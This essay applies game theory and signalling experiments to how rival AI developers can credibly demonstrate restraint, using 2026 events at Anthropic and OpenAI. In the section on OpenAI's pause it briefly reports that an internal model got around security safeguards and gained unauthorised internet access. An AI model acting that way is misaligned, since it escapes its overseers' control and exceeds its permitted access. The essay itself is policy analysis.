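# How rival AI developers can show good faith when neither can check the other

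## What rival developers can and cannot see of each other

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power. In 2026 the heads of some of these companies began to argue publicly that capabilities were advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. One response is restraint, meaning any choice to develop or release models more slowly or more carefully than competition alone would dictate. But a developer that shows restraint loses ground if its rivals continue at full speed, and those rivals do most of their work in private.

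On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Later that day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It gave the example of OpenAI's own pause in September, which it said had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

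Both companies had claimed restraint, and neither could go into the other's offices to check. A rival that hears such an announcement has to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to follow. If it disbelieves an honest announcement, both companies keep racing for no good reason, but if it believes a false one, it may lose its position, since the margins are thin. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

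### The view from outside

A rival can learn a fair amount without anyone's permission.

| What a rival can observe | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | The capability a developer has chosen to sell, and when | Whether a stronger model is already running in-house |
| Prices and access | Roughly how well supply is meeting demand | Why supply is tight or plentiful |
| Hiring | Which specialists join and leave | What they work on once inside |
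| Published reports | The tests and incidents a developer chose to disclose | Whatever it left out |
| Data-centre construction | How much computing power will exist | Which jobs run on it |

The last column lists most of what matters for judging a developer's restraint: its training runs, its unreleased models, how it uses its own models, and how much effort it puts into safety.

From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Even an honest account of a pause leaves doubt, because outsiders cannot tell small-scale research from preparation for the next big model. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

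Release dates are a poor guide to what a company already has. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, a figure rivals had to take on Anthropic's word. A model that speeds up its owner's research is an advantage whether or not anyone else can buy it.

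Safety effort is hard for rivals to see because employees can move into safety work without changing employer. UA.News reported that dozens of Anthropic's engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Such moves need not show up in hiring data. Some safety work also makes a developer harder to observe. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to stop thieves from taking their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this isolation also keeps out a rival's observers.

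A rival can also misread what it does see. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers. At the same time, the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because it was short of computing power, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Anyone who saw only the subscriptions page could have thought the company had stopped sales out of caution.

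Economists have started to model what rival developers can hide from each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. They focused on pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up, rather than stopping. When they let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival responded.

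### Two games that are easy to confuse

How much it matters that neither developer can check the other depends on what they want. Two models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, might describe their preferences. In both, each developer either restrains itself or races. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's.

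**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes the view that powerful actors do best by racing, and represents that view with payoffs for two actors, A and B. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

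**Assurance game**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A still wants to race if B races, but it prefers to restrain if B restrains. Both sides restraining and both sides racing are therefore stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race between states to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because such a race would be so dangerous.

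Axios called the developers' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, since restraining alone is the worst result in each. The games differ only in whether a developer would rather race or restrain when its rival is holding back. That preference is internal to the company, so outsiders cannot observe it directly.

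A sincere developer prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained rival, so its payoffs are those of the assurance game. An opportunist would rather race ahead while its rival holds back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer can be sincere in this sense purely out of self-interest. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, yet when the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits is high enough, pacing is the equilibrium and universal racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, much as in the assurance game.

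*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, draws a similar distinction for states and assigns racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. In its "Trust" world, both sides prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will exploit it. In its "Preemption" world, fear of a rival's first-mover advantage outweighs fear of catastrophe, and racing is the only stable outcome. Preemption is most likely when the two sides are almost level. This is worrying for companies only a few months apart, although losing a market is less serious for a company than losing its security is for a state. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, whatever reassurance the leader offers.

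A signal is an act or statement that changes what a rival believes about the sender's intentions. Two opportunists would each race even if they were certain the other would hold back, so signals would not restrain them. That would take something that alters the payoffs, such as a law, a fine or the threat of later retaliation. Signals can therefore help only if some developers are sincere and unsure whether their rivals are too.

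### How much trust restraint requires

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this situation for states that do not know whether they face a security-seeker or an aggressor. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains that each player in the model knows its own type but can only estimate the other's. A player's "trust" is the probability it assigns to the other being benign, and the trust threshold is the lowest level of trust at which restraint is worth the risk.

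Call a developer's payoff R if both restrain, T if it races against a restrained rival, P if both race, and S if it restrains alone. Let p be the probability that the rival is sincere, and suppose for now that sincere rivals restrain and opportunists race. Then, on average:

- restraining pays pR + (1 − p)S
- racing pays pT + (1 − p)P

Restraint is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). The left side is the benefit of matching a partner's restraint, weighted by the chance of having such a partner. The right side is the loss from being caught alone, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the threshold:

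**p\* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))**

In the assurance table R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, so p\* = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3. A sincere developer that sees a 50% chance of its rival showing restraint will race, because the expected payoff is 2 for restraint and 2.5 for racing. If its rival is equally sincere and equally unsure, both race and get 2 each, though both wanted mutual restraint, which would have given them 4 each.

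The sizes of the payoffs now matter, and nobody has measured them for real companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the ranking in their tables. The formula still shows what raises or lowers the threshold. If being caught alone is worse, say S = −2, then p\* rises to 4/5. If exploiting a restrained rival is less attractive, say T = 2, then p\* falls to 1/2.

Fear of a shared catastrophe changes a developer's incentives mainly by lowering T, the payoff from racing alone. Suppose both developers in the prisoner's dilemma above come to believe that a race by anyone, even one company alone, does 2 points of damage to everybody. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, but racing alone is now worth 2, mutual racing 0 and restraining alone −2. The game is now an assurance game, with p\* = 2/3. The gap between P and S is still 2, because restraining alone gives no protection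 against a danger the rival creates. So a developer can be very afraid of AI and still need a lot of trust in its rival before it slows down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their table to 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. That is technically correct, but because R equals T, the threshold is 1. A developer would have to be certain that its rival would show restraint, and even then it would be indifferent between restraint and racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint therefore depends on their other arguments, including that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

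It is also optimistic to assume that a sincere rival will hold back, because it will do so only if it trusts the other developer enough. Suppose A is 80% sure that B is sincere, and 80% sure that B, if sincere, trusts A enough to hold back. The chance that B holds back is then 64%, just short of the two-thirds A requires, so A races. To be useful, a signal from A may therefore have to convince B both that A is sincere and that A has confidence in B.

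People seem to need more reassurance than the formula implies. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 subjects, almost all of them undergraduates, who played two rounds for small sums. In the second round, benign players earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator, $0.33 if both defected and nothing for cooperating with a defector, which puts the threshold at one half. Even when players knew that the chance of a benign partner was two in three, benign pairs cooperated in the second round far less often than the theory predicts. When the chance was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even with first-round stakes at the middle levels that should have best let them show their intentions. Executives may behave differently from undergraduates playing for small sums, but the result is a reason to treat p\* as a minimum.

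### Claims that nobody can check

To raise a rival's belief above its threshold, a developer has to do something an opportunist would be less willing to do. Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. A sunk-cost signal requires the sender to give something up at the moment of sending, whatever happens later, as when a company leaves expensive chips idle. A hand-tying signal is easy to send but harms the sender if they go back on it, like a public promise with a penalty attached. A concession is an act of restraint or disclosure that gives up an advantage a rival could exploit.

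When a developer says it would slow down if others did, its rivals usually learn little about whether it is sincere. A sincere developer would say this, but so would an opportunist, which would benefit if a rival believed it and stopped.

A statement's credibility depends partly on whether anyone could catch a lie. Suppose a developer would gain G if a false claim were believed, the chance of exposure is q, and the developer would lose F if exposed. Lying is worthwhile when G is greater than q × F. If the chance of exposure is one in five and the loss is 10, a lie that would gain the developer less than 2 is not worth telling. A checkable claim therefore carries some information even if nobody has checked it yet. If a claim cannot be checked, q is zero and any gain makes lying worthwhile. Rivals can check "We will release nothing before January", because a release would show it was false.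 "We are not training anything large" is almost impossible for a rival with no access to check.

OpenAI published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, "despite its competitive sensitivity", to help establish a common yardstick. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, the values come from the company's internal code and third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that such values are hard to compare between laboratories. There is no evidence that the figures are wrong. But competitors can learn something useful from genuine figures and nothing from invented ones, so publishing puts an honest developer at a greater disadvantage than a dishonest one, the reverse of what a signal of good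 faith should do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. These evaluators could catch a false statement about a training run that no rival could test from outside. A rival would still have to judge how far to trust the evaluators and how long a breach might go unnoticed.

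## Concessions that cost the developer making them

A developer can give up a lot without proving its good faith. If an opportunist would have made the same concession, a rival can't tell from it whether the developer is sincere.

### How far a concession should change a rival's mind

Suppose developer A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is sincere. That is below the trust threshold of two-thirds from the assurance game, so A races. Then B makes a concession. Let s be the probability that a sincere developer would make it, and o the probability that an opportunist would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts A's new belief at:

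**0.4s / (0.4s + 0.6o)**

This reaches two-thirds only if o is at most a third of s. So if every sincere developer would make the concession, at most one in three opportunists can make it too.

| Sincere developers who concede | Opportunists who concede | A's belief if B concedes | A's belief if B does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40% | (cannot happen) |
| 100% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 67% | 25% |
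| 60% | 5% | 89% | 22% |

In the last two rows, some sincere developers hold back, perhaps because they fear that A will take advantage of them. B's silence is therefore evidence that B is insincere, but not proof.

A concession deters opportunists only if it costs them more than they would gain. Suppose winning A's trust is worth 10 to a sincere developer and 5 to an opportunist, in arbitrary units. If the concession costs 3, both will make it, and A's estimate should stay at 40%. If it costs 12, neither will. If it costs 8, the sincere developer would gain 2 and the opportunist would lose 3, so only the sincere developer will make it. Any cost between 5 and 10 separates the two.

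This works only if the opportunist has less to gain than the sincere developer, which is far from certain. In the payoff tables of the previous section, a sincere developer goes from 2 to 4 when mutual restraint replaces mutual racing. An opportunist also goes from 2 to 4 when its rival stops and it races on. With those numbers, an opportunist would make any concession that a sincere developer would make. The best reason for giving the opportunist a lower payoff is that it gains only until its rival notices and starts racing again, while the benefits of mutual restraint can last for years.

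Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more pessimistic about states. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their analysis, an aggressive state has more to gain from looking restrained than a restrained state does, because it gets the chance to dominate everyone else. It will therefore match any up-front sacrifice a restrained state would make and wait for that chance.

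Whether this carries over to companies depends on how long a lead lasts. If rivals catch up within months, 5 against 10 is plausible. If a few months of unopposed racing would let a company build self-improving AI that leaves everyone behind, the opportunist's 5 might be 50, and no delay an honest company could accept would deter the opportunist. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, since new people take charge and power may alter those who hold it. Even a sincere concession in November is therefore only partial evidence of a company's intentions the following summer.

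### Four ways to pay for a signal

Most of the theory of costly signals between rivals comes from the study of military threats. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes sinking costs from tying hands. A leader who mobilises troops sinks costs, while one who makes a public commitment ties his hands, because voters will punish him for abandoning it.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who ties his hands suffers no penalty if he keeps his word, whereas sunk costs are lost either way. Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

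Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's distinction combines two separate questions, which are when the sender bears the cost and whether the size of that cost depends on what the sender does later. Separating them gives four possible kinds of signal. The examples below apply these to AI developers.

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Amount depends on what the sender does later |
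|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | **Sunk:** leaving chips idle during a delay | **Reducible:** a deposit the developer gets back if it keeps its word |
| **Sender pays later** | **Installment:** a waiting period for every new model | **Tied hands:** a penalty for breaking a promise |

Quek illustrates installment costs with a nuclear base in an ally's territory. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost. Some installments are inescapable because dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it. The sender can stop paying others, so it may also need a tied-hands penalty to convince anyone that the payments will continue.

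A reducible cost is one the sender bears up front but can offset later by doing what it said it would. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantanamo. The evacuation was a burden at the time, but it would have reduced the losses from a war, so it made his threat to fight more believable. A developer trying to demonstrate restraint instead needs a cost that shrinks if it holds back. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which the sender hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. They consider this one of the more promising mechanisms, but it has little precedent, and the deposit would have to outweigh the gains from cheating.

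Most real signals involve several kinds of cost. Delaying a training run leaves some resources idle now, and announcing the delay puts the developer's reputation at risk if the announcement is false.

### How people respond to costly signals

Quek tested the four mechanisms in online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each of them saw one type of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

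| Type of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A large sunk cost made the threat more believable, but a small one did no better than none. Tied hands followed the same pattern. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and even at the highest level their improvement over a costless threat was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. Quek suggests that people may naturally expect a sender to go after money it can recover.

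The first column is a reason for caution, because the average rating of a threat with no cost attached ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, even though the threat was the same in each. Differences in wording seem to have shifted ratings by 1.34 points, while a large sunk cost shifted them by only 0.85. Ratings for reducible costs also rose steeply partly because they started low, and at the highest cost they were almost level with those for tied hands.

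These participants were rating a story, and when people have something at stake, sunk costs may persuade them even less. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three experiments in which some participants sent threats and others decided whether to give way. Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers gave way less often than senders expected. When threats cost nothing, 51% of receivers in an online experiment and 56% in a laboratory at MIT gave way.

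Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found more encouraging results among members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Both sinking costs and tying hands affected how much resolve these politicians saw in a foreign state. This is compatible with Quek's findings, because the Knesset study measured judgements and Quek's games measured behaviour. A rival's executives could think better of a company that had paused and still decline to pause themselves.

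All these experiments concerned threats, and people may be harder to convince with concessions. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public, respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

That kind of scepticism also discourages honest developers from making concessions. In the running example, a developer gains 10 if it wins a rival's trust and gives up 8 to make the concession. An honest developer that expects only a 70% chance of winning that trust would give up 8 for an average gain of 7. It would therefore not make the concession, and its rival would see one more company doing nothing.

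### Faking a concession that nobody can see

So far the opportunist has had to spend 8 to look sincere. If nobody can check, it has a cheaper option, which is to announce the concession and carry on as before. That lie has an expected cost of d × F, the chance of exposure times the penalty. An opportunist will choose whichever option costs less, so:

**effective cost = the smaller of c and d × F**

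where c is the cost of really making the concession. To keep opportunists out, the effective cost has to be at least 5, which is what they stand to gain. A real cost of 8 is high enough. But with a penalty of 20, d × F reaches 5 only when d is at least 0.25.

| Chance of exposure (d) | Cost of lying (d × 20) | Cost of really conceding | Opportunist's best result from seeming to concede |
|---|---|---|---|
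| 5% | 1 | 8 | +4 |
| 10% | 2 | 8 | +3 |
| 25% | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 8 | −3 |

These figures are only illustrative, but the structure matters in practice. If the chance of exposure is 10%, a developer that raises its real sacrifice from 8 to 9.5 gains no credibility, because the loss from lying stays at 2. It would be more credible if it used the extra 1.5 to let someone check.

A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. If the penalty F is 50, a 10% chance of exposure is enough. But heavy penalties also deter sincere developers if investigators make mistakes. A sincere developer in this example has a margin of only 2, so it will stay out if the risk of a false accusation is above 10% with a penalty of 20, or above 4% with a penalty of 50.

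The 25% figure also assumes that all opportunists are alike. If their gains were instead spread evenly between 2 and 8, still averaging 5, half of them would lie at a 25% chance of exposure, and A's belief would rise from 40% to only 57%. A 30% chance of exposure would be needed to reduce the share of opportunists who lie to one in three and raise A's belief to two-thirds. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a liar enjoys its full gain before being exposed. If exposure came early enough to wipe out that gain, a 20% chance would be enough to deter an opportunist that stood to gain 5.

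Escrow has the same weakness if the developer forfeits its deposit only when someone proves that it cheated. The terms could instead require the developer to prove that it complied before getting its deposit back, so that secrecy would count against a cheat. But it is difficult to prove that no secret training run exists anywhere. Patell and Guest say that ruling out hidden systems at the national level might require tracking large amounts of computing power.

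### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the initial stage of training. Lotz reported that the company would also begin waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the loss from the six-week delay substantial. If the "few months" between the leading American developers means three, six weeks is about half the gap. A few weeks earlier, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.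 At that rate, six weeks of work lost in late 2026 would represent about as much progress as twelve weeks of work in late 2025.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic also moved employees from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to safety work. These employees make models more capable and run them efficiently, and they are hard to replace.

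But Anthropic continued to sell its current models, so it kept its revenue, and it carried on with smaller-scale research. Delaying pretraining does not by itself stop a company from improving models it has already pretrained. There is also no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although other news may have contributed.

A sceptical rival could also explain the delay without assuming that Anthropic prefers mutual restraint:

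- **Security.** Amodei said the extra time would go partly into protecting the model's weights. An opportunist wants to keep thieves out too.
- **Recruitment.** Amodei wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down. A well-publicised delay could pay for itself in talent.
- **Legislation.** The same essay proposed a law that would slow every frontier developer. If Congress passed one, Anthropic would recover part of the ground it had given up.
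- **Scheduling.** The training run might have been late anyway. There is no evidence that it was, but a rival could not easily rule it out.

None of these reflects badly on a company, and several could be true of a sincere one. They matter because each reduces what an opportunist loses by delaying. If a developer loses 8 from a delay but gets back 4 in recruits and better security, the net loss is 4, and an opportunist with 5 to gain would go ahead with the delay.

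The best evidence on the other side is that nothing obvious forced Anthropic to delay its model. In a passage quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei denied that the delay followed any incident, or even "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". He also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

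Anthropic's record is harder to judge. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had on many occasions given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi replied that the company does the right thing at its own near-term expense only some of the time, and that it is sometimes forced to act in ways that are not obvious. If outsiders cannot tell forced sacrifices from voluntary ones, they should give a list of past sacrifices less weight than its length suggests.

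The 14-day wait is a weaker signal than the delay. It is an installment cost, which a company can stop incurring, and Lotz described it as experimental. The waits would add up to six weeks only after three new frontier models, and older models can presumably still help with research during each wait. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported the wait as a rule about Anthropic's own use of new models, so outsiders could not tell a breach on day three from compliance. Embedded evaluators might notice a breach, but without them d is close to zero. In Quek's experiments, small installment costs also earned no more belief than costless threats.

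Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days, after a flotation on 19 November that raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. The listing probably raises the penalty, F. American law allows shareholders to sue over materially false statements, and regulators can impose fines. Fraud rules apply to private companies too, but a listed company has many more shareholders, and its share price makes their losses easy to see. If the listing doubled the penalty in the example from 20 to 40, the chance of exposure needed to deter a liar would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

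This protection covers some statements much better than others. Documents could disprove the factual claim that "pretraining has not begun", but a "higher standard of safety" is too vague to disprove. Companies also have more legal latitude over plans than over facts, so Anthropic could probably drop the 14-day wait next year without having lied. The listing helps much less with d than with F, since shareholders cannot see into a data centre either. It also gives Anthropic new owners who may object to the next delay.

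The delay should make a rival somewhat more confident that Anthropic is sincere. A rival that starts at 40% confidence would stop racing only if it believed a sincere company was at least three times as likely as an opportunist to announce the delay, which is hard to argue. If the ratio were two to one, the rival's confidence would rise to 57% and it would keep racing.

### OpenAI's pause and its shelved release

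OpenAI had made its own sacrifices two months earlier. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

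These decisions may have cost OpenAI at least as much as Anthropic's delay cost Anthropic, but they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's intentions because an opportunist in the same position would also have had strong reasons to stop. A company whose model has just escaped its controls faces lawsuits, angry customers and government attention if it carries on and the model escapes again. Suppose a pause costs 8 but carrying on would have cost 5. The net sacrifice is only 3, which an opportunist would readily accept to look sincere. If every sincere developer and 80% of opportunists would pause after such an incident, A's belief rises from 40% to just 45%.

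When Anthropic slows down after trouble, that also counts for less as evidence of good faith. An earlier Anthropic pause, which Fortune (2026) covered at the start of September, also followed incidents.

Rivals can check that OpenAI shelved its release, although they cannot see whether it still uses the model internally. However, an opportunist might well have shelved the release too. Anthropic's decision to delay is stronger evidence of good faith, but rivals have to take it largely on trust.

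Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictability would help rivals judge a company's motives as well as check its conduct. A company that chooses when to pause can do so when pausing does little harm to its business, for instance when it is short of chips or already in trouble. If it has to follow a rule set in advance, some pauses will come at bad moments, which an opportunist would most want to avoid.

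## Endorsing a rival and signing joint statements

Praising a competitor's proposal can make a developer look reasonable and usually requires no sacrifice, whereas delaying a training run requires some, even if outsiders argue about how much. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body that would test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called a framework, apparently this one, "excellent". Clark added that everyone at the frontier of AI agreed that third parties should test AI systems.

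If Clark was right, his praise gave Google little new information about Anthropic. When every developer supports outside testing, rivals can't use that support to tell which developers are sincere. An opportunist might back the same plan because it expects the tests to delay Google more than itself.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They carry information only if the developers who make them actually behave better, and if this stays true once companies learn that making the commitment benefits them. Rosenstock suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and with an endorsement this is very easy. The same public signal can also mean different things to workers, customers, regulators and competitors, so a rival may be reading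 a message meant for Congress.

### When promises spread and when they fail

AI researchers had plenty of shared texts to sign long before 2026. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) cited a survey that found at least 84 documents containing ethics principles for AI, and a study that found ethical codes had almost no influence on how technology professionals behaved. The paper examines when people would follow such principles even though nobody enforces them.

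Their model has a population of 100, divided into groups of up to 20. Each member starts with the same endowment and either cooperates, giving up a fraction c of it, or defects, giving up nothing. If enough members of a group cooperate, the group avoids any further loss. If too few do, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their endowment with probability r. Defectors share in any success, so they always end up with more than the cooperators in their group.

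A self-interested member should therefore cooperate only if its contribution has a good enough chance of deciding the outcome:

**chance of being decisive × r × m > c**

Suppose that r × m is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of being decisive exceeds 20%. Suppose also that half the group must cooperate and that each other member is as likely to cooperate as not. The chance of being decisive is then 37.5% in a group of four, which is high enough, but 17.6% in a group of 20, which is too low. This is mildly encouraging for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them.

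Strategies spread through the population by imitation. The simulation repeatedly picks two members at random, and the first is more likely to copy the second's strategy if the second has earned more. With LaCroix and Mohseni's settings, a member has a 50% chance of copying someone who earned the same and a 73% chance of copying someone who earned 0.2 more (the endowment is 1). Members also sometimes switch strategies at random.

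Cooperation did better when it required little sacrifice, when groups were small, and when members thought failure was likely and would be serious. But requiring little sacrifice did not guarantee success. Under some settings a mix of cooperators and defectors was stable, yet most of the time nearly everyone still defected.

LaCroix and Mohseni's model contains no signals. They assumed that people who say they will cooperate do so, although they noted that declarations that are easy to make can be dishonest. This assumption removes the main difficulty that rival developers face. Their advice to keep agreements modest and undemanding, so that more people join, makes sense if everyone who signs will comply. If some won't, a less demanding text still attracts more signatures, but each signature is weaker evidence of good faith.

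Other models do include signals. According to *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), messages that don't lower the sender's payoff barely change which outcomes are stable, because everyone can send every message at random, which makes them all meaningless. A signal that slightly lowers the sender's payoff can work for a while as a "secret handshake" that cooperators use to recognise each other, until defectors arrive who give the same handshake and cheat.

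How much an impostor gains depends on which of the two games from the first section the developers are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that fakes the handshake gains by racing against a partner that trusted it. In the assurance game, a developer would rather hold back if its partner does, but talk still isn't completely reassuring. A nervous developer that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, so it also has a reason to sound cooperative.

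Joint statements are most useful to sincere developers that are already close to trusting each other. In an earlier example, A put the chance that B would hold back at 64%, just under the two-thirds it needed, partly because A was only 80% sure that a sincere B would trust it. If signing the same text raised that 80% to 85%, the chance that B would hold back would rise to 68%, and A would hold back too. A statement that shifted beliefs this slightly would not change the decision of a developer that thought its rival only 40% likely to be sincere.

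Members of a group can also use signals to tell each other when to cooperate. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015) models groups that sometimes face a danger requiring joint action. In the standard case, a group has nine members and needs five to contribute. Each member can send a costly signal, which has no meaning at the start, or stay silent, and then responds to what the majority did.

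Populations learned to use costly signals across a wide range of settings, even when free-riders shared the benefits. The costly signal most often came to mean "cooperate now", provided that sending it cost less than half as much as cooperating. Signalling became more common when success required more contributors. But when the danger was present 80% of the time, the meanings could keep shifting, because members could avoid the cost of signalling by letting silence mean "cooperate". A joint statement by AI developers could serve as an agreed alarm, but only if the developers then acted on it.

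### Which endorsements should change a rival's mind

An endorsement is better evidence of good faith if an opportunist would have been reluctant to give it, which is more likely when it goes against the speaker's own interests. For example, support for a mandatory waiting period is better evidence from a company that sells mainly through rapid releases than from one with nothing ready to release, because only the first company gives something up.

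It also helps if the speaker names a specific act, so that backing down would do the speaker the kind of political, reputational or monetary harm that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes. A developer that says it supports "responsible progress" has nothing to back down from. If it says it will support a particular bill, its rivals can see whether its lobbyists oppose that bill.

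A speaker's reputation matters because rivals learn more from statements they did not expect. If a company has called for restraint for years, its rivals have already taken that into account. They have more reason to reconsider when the call comes from someone known for the opposite view, particularly if it will anger that person's own supporters. One OpenAI employee, viemccoy, acknowledged when signing a statement on pacing that the decision would not please "my accelerationist followers", meaning those who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The blogger thezvi quotes the remark among other signatories' comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

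These last two conditions can conflict. According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because hawks meet less resistance at home when they make peace with an enemy. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this in survey experiments and found that hawks are better placed domestically than doves to begin a reconciliation. Their result concerns a leader's own public, so it does not show how the enemy would react. A hawk's offer should surprise the enemy more, but it is also less of a sacrifice if the hawk's supporters forgive it easily. The enemy does, however, have better reason to expect that the offer will survive opposition in the hawk's country.

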